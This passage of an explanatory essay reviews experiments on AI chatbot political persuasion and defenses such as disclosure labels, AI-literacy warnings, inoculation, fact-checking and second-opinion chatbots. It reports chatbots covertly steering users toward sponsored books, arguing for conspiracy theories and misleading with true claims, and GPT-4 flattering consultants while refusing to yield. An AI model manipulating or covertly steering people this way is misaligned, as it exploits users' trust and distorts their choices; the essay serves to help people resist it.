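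Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 percent of each group said they had, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The full disclosure made more people argue back. In that group, 15.5 percent wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" during the chat, compared with 7.1 percent of those who saw no disclosure. Only 79 percent could recall the disclosure afterwards, so it probably had a larger effect on the people who took it in. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that effect at 8.6 points.

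The full disclosure roughly halved the effect of claims that were mostly accurate. An automated fact-check rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's 12,681 claims accurate, and the rate was about the same in all three groups. Discounting these claims could still have been reasonable, since a campaign's chatbot has no reason to mention drawbacks. But the experiment had no chatbot making bad arguments for comparison, so it can't show whether disclosure helped people tell good arguments from bad ones or only made them more stubborn.

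A disclosure also protects people only if it is honest. A campaign that wants to mislead voters could describe its chatbot as a neutral guide, so the researchers want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### General warnings

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that could go with any chatbot and doesn't have to come from its operator. It explains that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them read the warning first.

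Orchinik and Rand report that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent, with an uncertainty range of 37 to 60 percent. In points, the reduction was 2.1, which is about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people who saw no warning moved on average. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently. Because the model argued against anyone with a clear opinion, part of the 8.4 points is probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't reduce. The warnings clearly helped, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 48 percent figure suggests. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

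In the Grok experiment, some people also learned which way the model would push them, but this made no detectable difference. The general paragraph alone seems to have been enough to put people on guard, and it did not significantly lower their trust in AI overall.

Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also weakens beneficial persuasion, but an experiment in *Just the Facts* is relevant. Costello and colleagues told some conspiracy believers in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points in the standard debunking dialogue. The difference could easily be chance, and the researchers estimated at least a 97 percent probability that the forewarned version kept at least half of the standard effect.

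If warnings halve political persuasion but leave debunking mostly intact, they are close to being as selective as a person would want. People who expect persuasion may look harder for weaknesses, and find fewer in the evidence that the moon landings happened than in the case for a housing policy. But the two sets of experiments used different warnings, models and subjects. Believers learned only that the AI had a goal, while Orchinik and Rand's participants read that an AI might manipulate them. A proper test would give the same warning to people talking to a bunking model and to a debunking one.

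### Warnings that didn't work

Other warnings have failed, even hard-to-miss ones. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people political ads written in a style that suited their personality. Some came with a pop-up saying that the ad seemed tailored to appeal to them, which stayed on the screen until they closed it. Across three studies with 1,767 people, participants rated the tailored ads more persuasive than other ads, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. The researchers measured how persuasive people found the ads, which can differ from how much the ads changed their views.

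*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which warning participants about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, also failed to reduce its influence. The assistant influenced participants more than the same suggestions shown as plain text, so part of the effect came from people writing the biased points into their own work.

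In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose books in experiments that compared ordinary search listings with chatbots, some of which covertly steered them toward sponsored titles. Labels during the task were not enough to make the persuasion clear. After the researchers explained everything, about 5 percent fewer wanted their book, and the great majority still kept it. Some may have liked the book, but telling people afterwards that a chatbot steered them seems to do little to undo their choice.

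### Practice at spotting tricks

Inoculation is a more ambitious kind of warning. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People who have seen a weak version of an argument refuted should resist the strong version better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes that people learn about AI in this way, by experiencing its failures instead of only reading about them. The evidence for this proposal comes from older work on other media. In the largest example, researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating and false choices, to about 5.4 million people as YouTube ads.

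*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, in which the training improved people's ability to tell reliable content from unreliable without making them distrust everything, as a selective discount requires. However, in five studies with 7,286 people, training on emotional manipulation helped people recognize it but made them better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

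Nearly all of this research used posts, headlines and videos, and *AI Watchdog* describes it as unclear whether the benefit carries over to conversations. It may not, because the training mostly covers emotional language and crude rhetoric, while the most persuasive political chatbots did best when they made many factual claims. A person trained to notice scapegoating would find little to object to in a calm but misleading list of statistics.

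Experience with AI may offer some protection by itself. In the bunking experiments, frequent AI users changed their beliefs less than others. This is a correlation, and the researchers measured the gap between bunking and debunking, so frequent users may also have been harder to move toward the truth.

### Arguing with the chatbot

Many people would check an AI's argument by challenging it. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study in which Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and her colleagues watched 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants do this. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

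When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it, more strongly as they pressed. It first added statistics that supported its original answer. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After that it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

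The study describes what GPT-4 wrote and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often the consultants gave in when they should have held firm. GPT-4 is also an old model now. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o gave way a good deal, as its instructions allowed. Whether a model holds its position under questioning therefore depends on its training and instructions, so neither holding firm nor giving way is a good sign of who is right.

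Kellogg and her colleagues advise people to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic answers instead of confident ones. They also want companies to run "judge agents," separate AI systems that criticize the first one's output. Walsh doesn't report any test of this advice, but the bunking experiments come close to testing the use of a second AI.

### What a person can do

**A person who writes down a rating of her view before the chat** can later detect a shift she might not feel. This takes a minute. She can also note who runs the chatbot and what they would like her to believe, since disclosing this halved persuasion in the British experiment. If she doesn't know who runs it, she has no basis for assuming that it will argue for the true side more often than not.

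One defense is to **ask for the opposite case in a new conversation**. In the bunking experiments, a second AI that corrected the first one's false claims reduced belief in the conspiracy theory to below its starting level. In Study 4, people whose AI had argued against the conspiracy theory also received corrections, and the debunking effect remained.

If she only tells a model to argue the other side, it may argue just as fluently against a true conclusion, and she could return to the mistaken belief she started with. It is better to paste in the first conversation and ask which claims are wrong or misleading and what is missing. Using another company's model makes it less likely that both models share a bias. She still can't give it the first chatbot's hidden instructions, which the correcting AI in the experiments had.

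**Checking a few claims** can help a reader judge whether a model is arguing for the wrong side. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, 22.8 percent of its relevant claims were false, compared with 4.5 percent when it argued against one. A reader who checks three claims at random therefore has about a 54 percent chance of catching a false one when the model argues for the conspiracy theory, and about 13 percent when it argues against it. If she starts at even odds, catching one raises the chance that the model is on the wrong side to about 81 percent, and finding none lowers it to about 35 percent. These figures assume that she checks as well as the researchers' fact-checker did and that false claims are spread evenly over conversations. False claims probably cluster in some conversations, which would make them harder to catch with three checks.

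**The next defense is to look for what the chatbot left out.** Checking claims hardly helps against a model that misleads with true statements. Under the truth constraint, 5.9 percent of GPT-4o's claims for conspiracy theories were false, as were 4.0 percent of its claims against them. Checking three claims would find an error 17 percent of the time when the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory and 12 percent of the time when it argued against one, which is almost no help in telling the two apart. A reader would learn more from someone knowledgeable who disagrees with the chatbot, but reading them takes much longer than the chat did, so it makes sense to save this for beliefs she will act on.

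**Imagining a public post.** People in Study 4 seem to have been more careful about posting than about believing. After debunking, the share who said they would publicly post in favor of their conspiracy theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After bunking, it rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4, and neither increase was statistically significant. Imagining posting a claim might therefore lead people to reject some falsehoods they would accept in a private rating. The researchers didn't test this as a defense, and it would probably do little against falsehoods that are socially acceptable to repeat.

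**A person can set a stricter standard when nobody can verify the answer.** The break-even calculation assumes that one side is true, which isn't the case for many policy questions and moral dilemmas. On these, she can change her mind only as far as an AI's argument gives her a fact she has checked or a consideration whose relevance she can see for herself. Finding the argument persuasive is not enough, because in Landes and colleagues' experiment a bare recommendation swayed people nearly as much as one with good reasons.

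She can also wait before signing a petition or giving money, since most of the AI's effect in the British study of expert persuaders had worn off about ten months later. If she rates the question again a few weeks later and still agrees, she has a better reason to act. Waiting also reduces support for good causes, since some people who would have given that day will forget.
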